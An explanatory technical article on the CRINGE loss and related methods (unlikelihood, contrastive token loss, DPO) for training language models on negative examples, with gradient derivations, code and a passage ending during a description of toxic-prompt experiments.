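# The CRINGE loss and its pairwise and iterative variants

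## Training a language model on what it should not say

The CRINGE loss is a method for training a language model on bad responses as well as good ones. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues at Meta AI introduced it in *The Cringe Loss* in November 2022, and the name stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from what its trainers want, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. With the usual loss, a language model only learns to imitate its training text. CRINGE adds a second term for text that the model should not imitate. A version from December 2023 extends the method to pairs of responses in which one is better than the other.

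### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary $V$. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $s_x$ is the logit of token $x$, the probability of token $x_t$ at position $t$, after the earlier tokens $x_{<t}$, is

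$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(s_{x_t})}{\sum_{x' \in V} \exp(s_{x'})}.$$

To write a response, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the $k$ most probable ones.

Standard training takes text that people wrote and, at each position, applies the cross-entropy loss to the token that actually came next:

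$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A model with a toy vocabulary of three words, "have", "don't" and "purple", might give them logits of 2, 1 and 0 after the word "I". The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the training text continues with "have", the loss is 0.41; if it continues with "purple", the loss is 2.41 and the correction is much larger. Since the probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of "have" lowers the other two. But the loss doesn't indicate which of those two would have been the worse mistake. Slurs, contradictions and harmless synonyms are all treated only as tokens that did not come next.

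### Why good text leaves faults

Models trained this way learned to produce a lot of unwanted text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five language models the opening halves of web sentences, sampled 25 continuations of each opening, and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. Even with harmless openings, the chance of at least one toxic continuation ranged from 44% to 60% across the five models. It was 50% for GPT-3, the largest of them. With toxic openings, it exceeded 80% for all five.

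Part of the explanation is the training text. Gehman and colleagues found plenty of offensive material in the web pages used to train GPT-2, so they tried the obvious remedy of cleaner data. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents cut the share of harmless openings for which it produced something toxic from 48% to 23%, and the share of toxic openings from 88% to 59%. This was one of the best results in their comparison, but the model still produced something toxic for more than half of the toxic openings.

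Contradiction is harder to attribute to dirty data. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, collected dialogues in which chatbots contradicted themselves. In one, the bot describes itself as a stay-at-home mom but, when asked how many kids it has, replies "I don't have any kids yet". That reply would be fine in another conversation. Nie and colleagues noted that even the largest chatbots of the time, which had up to 9.4 billion parameters, still contradicted themselves.

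The repetition in language models' output suggests a problem with the training loss itself. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found that under greedy decoding 43% of the short word sequences in a model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model was trained on human text, so the repetition did not come from its data. Welleck and colleagues argued that cross-entropy optimises the whole probability distribution one token at a time, and gives little weight to the few top-ranked tokens that decoding uses or to how small errors accumulate over a long passage.

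Predicting the next token of a web page is also a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The measurements above all describe models that newer ones have long surpassed, so the rates should not be read as current. But cross-entropy has no way to use an example of what *not* to write, regardless of the model's size.

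### Good/bad labels and preference pairs

People can supply that missing information in two forms. The first is a judgement of a single response as good, which makes it a positive example, or bad, which makes it a negative example. These labels take little effort to give, and a deployed product can collect them from its users. For example, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of people chatting to Meta's BlenderBot 3.

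Alternatively, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, which yields a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Comparison suits tasks such as summarising, where several answers are acceptable but some are better than others. It is also often easier than writing a good answer. The resulting labels are somewhat noisy, since annotators in that project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

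Preference pairs and good/bad labels carry different information. A preference pair shows only which response is better, so both may be excellent or both terrible. Relabelling every winner "good" and every loser "bad" therefore adds a judgement that the annotators never made. Conversely, a method built for pairs cannot use a single response labelled "bad" until someone finds or generates a better response to the same prompt.

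### Reward models, PPO and DPO

By 2022 the best-known way to use human judgements was reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a reward model, a second network trained on those judgements to score or classify responses automatically. For good/bad labels, an ordinary classifier will do. For preference pairs, Ouyang and colleagues trained a network $r$ that outputs one number for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, using the loss

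$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's.

The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. The usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Its main feature is a limit on each update. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one (for a language model, the action is the next token) and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. On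 seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this band and −0.39 with no limit on updates.

For language models, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, to limit how far training could exploit the reward model's errors. Annotators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the method is complex, because besides the language model and the reward model, it needs a reference copy of the starting model and, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a learned value function that helps estimate how much better than expected each action was.

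Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is the same goal: high reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving that equation for the reward gives

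$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, produces the DPO loss for one pair. It is easiest to read in terms of the margin, which is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

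$$m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

If $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the same margin under the reference model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The DPO loss falls as the preferred response's probability, measured relative to the reference model, rises compared with the rejected response's. Training needs only the pairs and two copies of the language model, and it runs much like ordinary supervised training. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs that people have already judged. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

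### Penalising individual tokens

A separate line of work, older than DPO, stayed closer to cross-entropy and added a term for unwanted tokens. Welleck and colleagues proposed the unlikelihood loss. For a token $x^-$ that should not appear at a given position,

$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\log\big(1 - p(x^- \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

The loss is near zero when the token's probability is low and grows without limit as that probability approaches one. Welleck and colleagues wanted to reduce repetition, so they penalised words that had already appeared in the passage, while still using cross-entropy to train the model on the correct next word.

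The unlikelihood penalty can be applied to problems other than repetition. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) used it to train on whole negative examples, three years before CRINGE. The paper took responses labelled as contradicting the conversation and penalised every token at its position in the text.

The weakness of unlikelihood is that it doesn't specify which tokens should gain the probability that the negative token loses. If "don't" is the negative token in the three-word example, its probability is 0.24 and the unlikelihood loss is 0.28. Raising the logit of "purple" from 0 to 3, with the other logits unchanged, lowers the probability of "don't" to 0.09 and the loss to 0.09. The loss improves even though the most likely continuation of "I" is now "purple". Cross-entropy on good text discourages such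 outcomes, but the unlikelihood penalty itself does not.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, made this criticism and offered a replacement, the contrastive token loss. It compares the logits of the negative tokens directly with the logit of the label token, meaning the token that correctly comes next:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CT} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{x^- \in S} \exp\big(s_{x^-} - s_{x_t}\big)\Big).$$

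$x_t$ is the label token and $S$ is the set of negative tokens. Jiang and colleagues filled $S$ with the tokens just before the current position (60 of them in the main experiment), excluding the label token. If $S$ contained the entire rest of the vocabulary, the loss would be cross-entropy, so the new loss is cross-entropy with the contrast limited to the tokens that cause trouble. With "have" as the label and "don't" as the only negative token, the toy loss is 0.31 regardless of the score for "purple".

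Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia articles with the contrastive token loss added to cross-entropy, then measured what share of the four-token sequences in its greedy continuations were repeats. The share was 50.9% with cross-entropy alone. Unlikelihood training reduced it to 33.9%, or to 14.4% in a stronger variant that also penalises repeats in the model's own output. The contrastive token loss reduced it to 0.8%, slightly below the 1.1% in human text.

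Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, hardly changed on long passages (18.0 to 18.7) but rose from 26 to 64 on passages of 50 tokens. Lower repetition also did not clearly improve the writing in other ways. After the researchers removed the very repetitive cases, crowd workers preferred the contrastive model's continuations to those of the stronger unlikelihood variant by 48% to 43%, which is not a significant difference.

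The loss has a more basic limitation for negative examples, which is that it requires a label token, the correct token at each position. Jiang and colleagues trained on good text, where the correct token is the next one in the text. In a response labelled bad, the next token is the *negative* token, and nothing is available to use as $x_t$ in the formula. In the earlier example of the stay-at-home mom with no kids, the bot's reply continued with "don't" after "I". "Have", "stay" or "actually" would have worked there, or the reply could have opened with "Two" and never contained "I". The thumbs-down doesn't indicate which of these is correct. It doesn't even identify "don't" as the mistake, because it applies to the whole response, including the words that were fine.

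In 2022, someone with a set of bad responses could use unlikelihood, which neither needs nor supplies an alternative token, or try to find a correct token for every position, which is impractical. Adolphs and colleagues kept Jiang's contrast between positive and negative tokens, but sampled the positive token from the model's own top-k predictions, excluding the negative token. This assumes that the model's other top predictions are usually acceptable, which seems reasonable for a model that already writes fluently and fails occasionally, but less so for one whose top predictions are mostly bad.

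### Chronology

The first CRINGE paper, in November 2022, dealt only with good/bad labels. Its conference version, *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2023), appeared in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto. In June 2023, Xu and colleagues had presented BlenderBot 3x, a successor to BlenderBot 3 trained on its users' conversations and ratings. CRINGE was among the methods they compared. The DPO paper, released in May 2023, drew attention towards preference pairs. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extended the loss to such pairs. It was released on 27 December 2023 and revised in April 2024. This later method is called Pairwise CRINGE, and the original is called Binary CRINGE when the two need to be distinguished. Jing Xu, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Jason Weston worked on all three projects,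 and Weston also co-wrote both unlikelihood papers from 2019.

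## How the CRINGE loss treats one negative token

When an annotator labels the stay-at-home mom's reply, "I don't have any kids yet", as bad, every token in it counts as a negative token, and the loss treats each position separately. After "I", the negative token is "don't". Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens and the model gives them these probabilities: "don't" 0.40, "have" 0.30, "stay" 0.15, "actually" 0.10 and "purple" 0.05.

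### Drawing a substitute

At one position, the procedure of Adolphs and colleagues has four steps:

1. Find the $k+1$ tokens with the highest logits.
2. Rule out the negative token if it is among them. If it isn't, rule out the lowest-scoring of the $k+1$ instead. Either way, exactly $k$ candidates remain.
3. Apply the softmax to the candidates' logits and draw one candidate at random. This is the sampled positive token.
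4. Compute the cross-entropy loss as if the negative token and the sampled positive token were the whole vocabulary, and the sampled one were the correct answer.

If $s_{neg}$ and $s_{pos}$ are the logits of the two tokens, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{Cr} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{pos})}{\exp(s_{pos}) + \exp(s_{neg})} = \log\big(1 + \exp(s_{neg} - s_{pos})\big).$$

This is Jiang's contrastive token loss with a single negative token and a sampled token in place of the label. The published PyTorch code handles a whole batch at once. For a single position it boils down to a few lines:

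```python
def cringe(logits, neg, k):
    top = torch.topk(logits, k + 1)
    scores = top.values.clone()
    hit = top.indices == neg
    if hit.any():
        scores[hit] = -1e10      # rule out the negative token
    else:
        scores[-1] = -1e10       # or the last of the k+1
    i = Categorical(logits=scores).sample()
    return softplus(logits[neg] - top.values[i])  # log(1 + exp(.))
```

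With $k = 3$, the four highest-scoring tokens in the example are "don't", "have", "stay" and "actually". Excluding "don't" leaves three candidates, which the softmax gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. "Purple" cannot be drawn. The loss is 0.847 if "have" is drawn, 1.299 for "stay" and 1.609 for "actually". It is largest for "actually" because, of the three, its score is the furthest below that of "don't".

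If the annotated reply had begun "I purple", the other branch of step 2 would apply. "Purple" isn't among the top four, so the code would drop "actually" and draw from "don't", "have" and "stay". The substitute would most often be "don't", which is wrong in this conversation but far better than "purple".

The full training loss is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{Cr},$$

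in which the cross-entropy term covers the tokens of positive examples and the CRINGE term covers those of negative examples. The code computes both terms for every token and multiplies one of them by zero, depending on the label. Nothing else about the model changes, and generating text costs the same as before. Adolphs and colleagues set $k$ to 5 in all their experiments. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 5 for toxic replies and contradictions, and used 0.5 for human-rated chats. The code's default is $k = 1$, which removes the randomness and always contrasts the negative token with the model's best alternative.

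### Which logits move

Gradient descent moves each logit against the derivative of the loss. Differentiating the CRINGE loss with respect to $s_{neg}$ gives $\exp(s_{neg})/(\exp(s_{neg})+\exp(s_{pos}))$. Each probability is the exponential of a logit divided by the same total, so the total cancels and the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{Cr}}{\partial s_{neg}} = \frac{p_{neg}}{p_{neg}+p_{pos}} = q, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{Cr}}{\partial s_{pos}} = -q.$$

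Only the logits of the negative token and the sampled positive token appear in the formula, so every other derivative is zero. A training step of size 1 on the CRINGE loss would lower the negative token's logit by $q$ and raise the positive token's logit by the same amount.

For the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p_{neg})$, the chain rule multiplies $1/(1-p_{neg})$ by the derivative of the softmax. That derivative is $p_{neg}(1-p_{neg})$ for the negative token's own logit and $-p_{neg}\,p_j$ for the logit of any other token $j$. The results are

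$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{UL}}{\partial s_{neg}} = p_{neg}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{UL}}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{p_{neg}\,p_j}{1-p_{neg}}.$$

Unlikelihood therefore pushes the negative token down by $p_{neg}$ and pushes *every* other token up, in proportion to the probability it already has. The upward pushes add up to $p_{neg}$.

In the example, $q$ is 0.57 if the draw is "have", 0.73 if "stay" and 0.80 if "actually". The average push on "don't", weighted by the chance of each draw, is about 0.66. Unlikelihood has a loss of 0.511 and a push of 0.40. The last two columns below show the probabilities after a small step, in which each logit moves by a tenth of its push.

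| Token | Probability | Average CRINGE push | Unlikelihood push | After CRINGE | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| don't (negative) | 0.400 | −0.66 | −0.40 | 0.379 | 0.387 |
| have | 0.300 | +0.31 | +0.20 | 0.313 | 0.308 |
| stay | 0.150 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| actually | 0.100 | +0.15 | +0.07 | 0.103 | 0.101 |
| purple | 0.050 | 0 | +0.03 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

At equal $\alpha$, CRINGE's push on the negative token is at least as strong as unlikelihood's. Two tokens' probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so $q$ is at least $p_{neg}$. The gap is widest when the model is undecided among many tokens. If the negative token and the sampled one both have a probability of 0.02, CRINGE's push is 0.5 and unlikelihood's is 0.02. CRINGE's push depends on the negative token's probability relative to the sampled token's, while unlikelihood's depends on its absolute probability.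 A larger $\alpha$ for unlikelihood can make up part of the difference, but no single constant turns $p_{neg}$ into $q$ at every position.

The two losses are closer relatives than their usual descriptions suggest. Jiang and colleagues classed unlikelihood as a loss with no contrast between positive and negative tokens. But some rearranging gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(s_{neg} - \log\textstyle\sum_{j \neq neg}\exp(s_j)\big)\Big),$$

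which is the CRINGE formula with one change: the pooled score of all the other tokens replaces the score of one sampled token. Unlikelihood contrasts the negative token with everything else at once, and CRINGE contrasts it with one plausible rival at a time.

### Tokens that CRINGE leaves alone

The "purple" row of the table may look odd. CRINGE doesn't touch that logit, yet the probability rises from 0.0500 to 0.0506, slightly *more* than under unlikelihood (0.0505). The reason is normalisation. Every probability changes when the total in the softmax does. Lowering "don't" takes more off the total than raising a less probable token adds, and every untouched token gains as a result. For a small step of size $\eta$, the relative change in each untouched token's probability is

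$$\eta\, q\,(p_{neg} - p_{pos}).$$

If the sampled positive token is the more probable of the two, the sign flips and the untouched tokens lose a little probability. A contrastive loss can therefore change the probabilities of irrelevant tokens. Jiang and colleagues list these tokens as "unchanged", which is true only of the gradient on their logits.

The other tokens' logits stay fixed only in theory, because training adjusts the model's parameters rather than the logits. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, a token's logit is the dot product of the model's hidden state at that position and a vector belonging to the token. A CRINGE update shifts the hidden state towards the sampled positive token's vector and away from the negative token's. This also raises the logits of tokens with vectors similar to the positive token's and lowers those of tokens with vectors similar to the negative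 token's. That may well help, if lowering the logit of one insult also lowers those of its near-synonyms. But the arithmetic for a single position can therefore only approximate what training does.

### Does unlikelihood promote poor tokens?

Adolphs and colleagues adopted Jiang's objection that unlikelihood boosts irrelevant tokens. Unlikelihood does raise the logit of every other token, including "purple", but in proportion to the token's current probability, so "have" gets six times the increase that "purple" gets.

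Later work on reinforcement learning describes the same pattern as the opposite problem. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls it the squeezing effect, in which pushing an output down moves probability mainly towards whatever was already most likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that, among the alternatives to a penalised token, the most probable one receives the largest logit increase. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a "rich-get-richer" dynamic in which valid but less likely lines of reasoning lose probability. These papers analyse somewhat different losses, but the ratio between the pushes on any two alternatives is the same as for unlikelihood.

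The table supports this. After the small step under unlikelihood, "have" has gained about 65% of the probability that "don't" lost, and "purple" about 4%. A proportional split would have given them 50% and 8%. Under CRINGE, their shares are 62% and 3%, averaged over draws. These results suggest that the two losses redistribute probability in much the same way, and that neither gives much of it to "purple".

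Unlikelihood can even make poor tokens less likely. Suppose "don't" has a probability of 0.10, "have" 0.80, and "stay" and "purple" 0.05 each. Unlikelihood still raises the logit of "purple", but it raises that of "have" so much more that a step of the same size lowers the probability of "purple" from 0.0500 to 0.0497.

Unlikelihood had a further safeguard in its original use. Welleck and colleagues applied it to ordinary text, where cross-entropy on the correct token at the same position lowers the logits of all the others. They showed that with $\alpha = 1$ the combined loss raises the logits of unrelated tokens only if the negative token's probability exceeds 0.5; for other weights the threshold is $1/(1+\alpha)$. If the data had supplied "have" as the correct word in the example, the logit of "purple" would have changed by −0.017 instead of +0.033. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding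 Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) finds the same kind of threshold for unlikelihood when each bad response is paired with a good one.

*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) objects to what happens when the negative token is above the threshold. Normally the push on the correct token shrinks as its probability grows, so training settles down. Above the threshold, the push is larger than 1 and grows with that probability. The problem is limited because the push still points in the right direction and drops back once the negative token falls below the threshold.

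A bad response on its own has no correct token at the same position, so this protection doesn't apply, and the cross-entropy term acts only on other text. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, tested a similar case. They trained T5, a 220-million-parameter model, to summarise articles and to reply to online comments. An automatic detector then marked the invented facts in its summaries and the toxic words in its replies. They trained the model further with unlikelihood on the marked tokens and cross-entropy on the rest of its output.

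The unwanted content fell by more than three-quarters in both tasks. But a stray "??" appeared in 1.1% of the summaries and 5.4% of the replies, up from almost none with the original model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the loss not specifying which tokens should gain the probability it takes from the negative token.

The replacement loss from Zhang and colleagues trains the model towards a fixed target distribution. The target comes from a copy of the original model, with the negative token's probability set to zero and the others rescaled to sum to one. In the running example, the targets would be 0.50 for "have", 0.25 for "stay", 0.17 for "actually" and 0.08 for "purple". In one version, they changed only the loss on the marked tokens, and the number of stray question marks in the replies fell from 1,122 to 1.

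The complaint about unlikelihood has some merit, but not for the reason the logit gradients suggest. The targeted method gives "purple" a *larger* share than unlikelihood's first step does, yet it produces cleaner text. The trouble more likely builds up over many updates to shared parameters, with nothing in the loss to correct drift. Zhang and colleagues did not test CRINGE. CRINGE gives more direction than unlikelihood because each update raises a specific token, but it doesn't specify the whole distribution either.

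### Is unlikelihood unstable?

Several papers from 2026 make a different criticism of unlikelihood, that its gradients explode when the model is confident in the negative token. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same gradients as above in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* and point to the factor $p_{neg}/(1-p_{neg})$ in the gradients for the other tokens. This factor is 99 when $p_{neg}$ is 0.99, and it goes to infinity as $p_{neg}$ approaches 1.

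The factor grows without bound as $p_{neg}$ approaches 1, but the push on each token stays bounded because the factor is multiplied by $p_j$. The other tokens share the probability not assigned to the negative token, so $p_j$ is at most $1-p_{neg}$ and the push is at most $p_{neg}$, which is below 1. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same bound.

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) also warn of gradient explosions in *Negative Self-Distillation*, but in their appendix they derive a gradient on the negative token's logit that equals the token's probability multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. For a given gate value, this gradient is linear in the probability, and it never exceeds 1.

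The confusion seems to come from mixing up two derivatives. The derivative of the loss with respect to the *probability* is $1/(1-p_{neg})$, which grows without limit as $p_{neg}$ approaches 1. The derivative with respect to the *logit*, which is what the network outputs, stays bounded because the softmax contributes a factor of $1-p_{neg}$ that cancels the denominator. The loss value does grow without limit, but so does the CRINGE loss, and both grow roughly linearly with the gap between logits.

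Computing the probability first and the logarithm afterwards can cause a numerical error, because a probability that rounds to exactly 1 leads to the logarithm of zero. *Pivot-SD* (2026), a training method for language models that fill in masked text, avoids this by clipping the probability just below 1. CRINGE's code avoids it by working from the logits.

Still, Mu and colleagues had practical reasons to give the unlikelihood term a weight of only 0.0001. At that weight, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 35.4% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 26.7% at 0.0003 and 30.2% at 0.0005. The scores don't fall steadily as the weight rises, so some of the difference is probably noise, but weights this small would hardly matter if the penalty were mild.

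Their factor of 99 suggests a better explanation if it is read as a ratio. When a token has a probability of 0.99, cross-entropy pushes it up by 0.01 in a good example, while unlikelihood pushes it down by 0.99 in a bad one, which is 99 times as hard. Mu's team deliberately picked wrong solutions in which the model was confident, so many tokens received close to the maximum penalty. No single gradient explodes, but together they can outweigh the corrections from good text. CRINGE has the same problem, because its push on the negative token is at least as large.

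### When the substitute is also bad

The sampled positive token is a guess, and Adolphs and colleagues list this reliance on the model's own predictions as a limitation. They tested models with 400 million and about 3 billion parameters and saw gains with both, but did not determine how model quality affects the loss.

The mom's reply shows how the guess can go wrong. "Have" is the most likely draw after "I", and it could lead to "I have two boys" or just as easily to "I have no children", which is the same contradiction in other words. The loss depends only on the next token, so it rewards the opening of both sentences. Toxic text is harder still, because if the model's top predictions after a hostile message are five different insults, and one of them is the negative token, CRINGE lowers the probability of that insult and raises the probability of another.

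CRINGE's guess at a better token also tends to be worst when the loss raises that token's logit the most. Suppose the negative token has a probability of 0.90 and the best alternative has 0.02. If CRINGE samples that alternative, $q$ is 0.98, so the loss raises the logit of an unlikely token by nearly the maximum amount. Unlikelihood would raise it by 0.18. In such cases, the criticism that a loss promotes poor tokens applies more to CRINGE than to unlikelihood.

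CRINGE also has the loophole that lets "purple" take over. Once a poor token's logit is high enough to enter the top $k$, the procedure can draw it as a positive and raise it again. If it becomes the model's most likely token, the CRINGE loss for "don't" is low, just as the unlikelihood loss is. Starting from a fluent model protects CRINGE, because "purple" is then far outside the top five and no CRINGE update aims to raise it.

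Any choice of $k$ can reinforce a bad substitute for the negative token. With $k = 1$, the loss always reinforces the model's most probable alternative, even if it is a bad one. A larger $k$ spreads the reinforcement over more tokens, but includes less probable ones. Later training can correct a bad substitute if good examples lower its probability through the cross-entropy term, or if it appears as a negative token in another bad response. Repeated rounds of training make the second correction more likely, because they add the model's new mistakes to the data.

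### Harmless tokens in bad responses

CRINGE penalises "I", "have", "any" and "yet" along with "don't" because the label covers the whole reply. Even "don't" could have been part of an acceptable reply, such as "I don't get much sleep with three of them". Zhang and colleagues similarly note that the first token of a multi-token phrase isn't bad by itself, since it often has an acceptable continuation.

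The penalty is heaviest for the most predictable words. Suppose a bad reply contains "a lot of", and the model gives "of" a probability of 0.98 after "a lot". Unlikelihood lowers the logit of "of" by 0.98. If CRINGE draws an alternative with a probability of 0.005, it lowers the logit of "of" by 0.995 and raises the alternative's logit by the same amount. But "of" was correct, and there were hardly any sensible alternatives. Pei and colleagues observe that tokens with a probability above 0.9 are mostly punctuation, prepositions and fixed phrases. Penalizing such tokens is a stronger argument against unlikelihood than the argument about exploding gradients, and it applies equally to CRINGE.

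What protects such words is the cross-entropy term, because they occur in good examples too. A simplified case shows how far the protection goes. Suppose a token appears $n_+$ times in good examples and $n_-$ times in bad ones, always in contexts that the model cannot tell apart. With unlikelihood, the total loss is $-n_+\log p - \alpha\, n_- \log(1-p)$, and its minimum is at

$$p = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + \alpha\, n_-}.$$

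With 90 good occurrences and 10 bad ones, the token's probability settles at 0.90 when $\alpha = 1$ and at 0.64 when $\alpha = 5$, the largest value that Adolphs and colleagues tried. Good examples alone would have taken it to 1. CRINGE's downward push is at least as strong as the one used in this calculation, so the probability settles no higher under CRINGE.

The effect is weaker in practice because contexts differ. The model conditions on the conversation and the reply so far, so it can learn to make "of" less likely only in replies that are already going wrong, which it would then rarely write anyway. This separation doesn't always work. When Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3x on unsafe negative examples, the model produced incoherent output. Adolphs and colleagues also found that removing one fault sometimes worsened performance on other dialogue measures, and suggested controlling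 this with a smaller $\alpha$ or fewer rounds.

One remedy is to label individual words rather than the whole response. Zhang and colleagues argue that this need not take much longer, because an annotator who marks a text as offensive usually has to find the offensive part first. A thumbs-down click, however, doesn't identify which words were bad. Tokens can also be selected automatically. *Pivot-SD* applies unlikelihood only at selected tokens of a failed answer, on the grounds that the rest often contains valid syntax or correct algebra.

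Other methods change the shape of the penalty. *RIFT* (2026) replaces the logarithm with a penalty that is linear in the token's probability, to keep the gradients bounded. The gradient on the logit was already bounded, but the change shrinks it to $p(1-p)$, which is small for confident tokens. At a probability of 0.99, it is 0.01 instead of 0.99. This spares the harmless "of", but it also spares confident mistakes, which *RIFT* itself lists as errors that need a strong penalty. A penalty that depends only on probability can't separate the two cases. Pei and colleagues pass the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid, which has a similar effect. The gradient on the logit peaks at a probability of about two-thirds, then falls to zero as the probability approaches 1.

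For that reason, Pei and colleagues also run the model twice over each of its answers to a maths problem, once normally and once with a prompt that tells it to reason carelessly. They penalise only the tokens that become more probable under the careless prompt, in proportion to the increase. A comma is about equally likely in both runs, so it receives little penalty.

The method, combined with a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks by 7.5 percentage points. But in a sample of 100 training problems, the filter still gave style tokens between 2.6 and 3.5 times the average weight of reasoning tokens.

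## Replies to toxic prompts: train, label, train again

Chatbots trained on internet conversations tend to answer insults with insults because they imitate people online, who often do the same. Adolphs and colleagues first tested CRINGE on this behavior. When a prompt expressed hatred for some people and the hope that they would die, the chatbot without CRINGE training replied that it would like to see them "go out with a bang".

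The GPT-2 results of Gehman and colleagues showed that cleaner training data is a limited remedy. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) pointed out that chatbots often copy words from the message they are answering, and that a chatbot that has never seen offensive language may copy that too. Negative examples can expose a model to such language in training while teaching it not to produce it.

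### The chatbot and its training data

The experiment reused a setup that Arora, Shuster and colleagues had built a few months earlier to test a rival method in *DIRECTOR* (2022). The chatbot was the 400-million-parameter version of the first BlenderBot, trained on Reddit conversations. Its safety training used three sets of human-labelled text.

The largest was Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a set of comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. It grew out of *Ex Machina* (2016), a study by Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon at the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The version Meta's researchers used has about 147,000 comments, roughly 10% of them offensive.

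The second set comes from *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019). The researchers asked crowd workers for messages that people would find unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. For part of the set, the workers had to find offensive messages that a classifier mislabeled as safe. The researchers then retrained the classifier on those messages and asked the workers to find more. None of the messages sampled from the first round contained profanity, compared with 13% of those that workers wrote without having to get past a classifier. Negation and figurative language were more common in the first-round messages.

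The third set came from the 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues, in which crowd workers held 14-turn conversations with chatbots and tried to goad them into saying something offensive. It has 5,784 conversations and about 79,000 utterances. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and a third of those came from the bots.

Most of this safety data consists of single messages, but training a chatbot requires pairs of prompts and replies. Arora and colleagues used each message as both prompt and reply, which worked better than the other solutions they tried. Adolphs and colleagues followed their setup and presumably did the same. If so, a typical negative example in the first round of training showed a chatbot repeating an insult word for word. Chatbots do make this mistake, but it covers only a small part of the range of toxic replies.

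### Measuring safety and ordinary conversation

To measure safety, the researchers gave each model offensive comments from the Wikipedia test set and used a 300-million-parameter classifier to label its replies. The score is the share of replies labelled safe. Arora and colleagues had trained this classifier on the same three sets of safety data.

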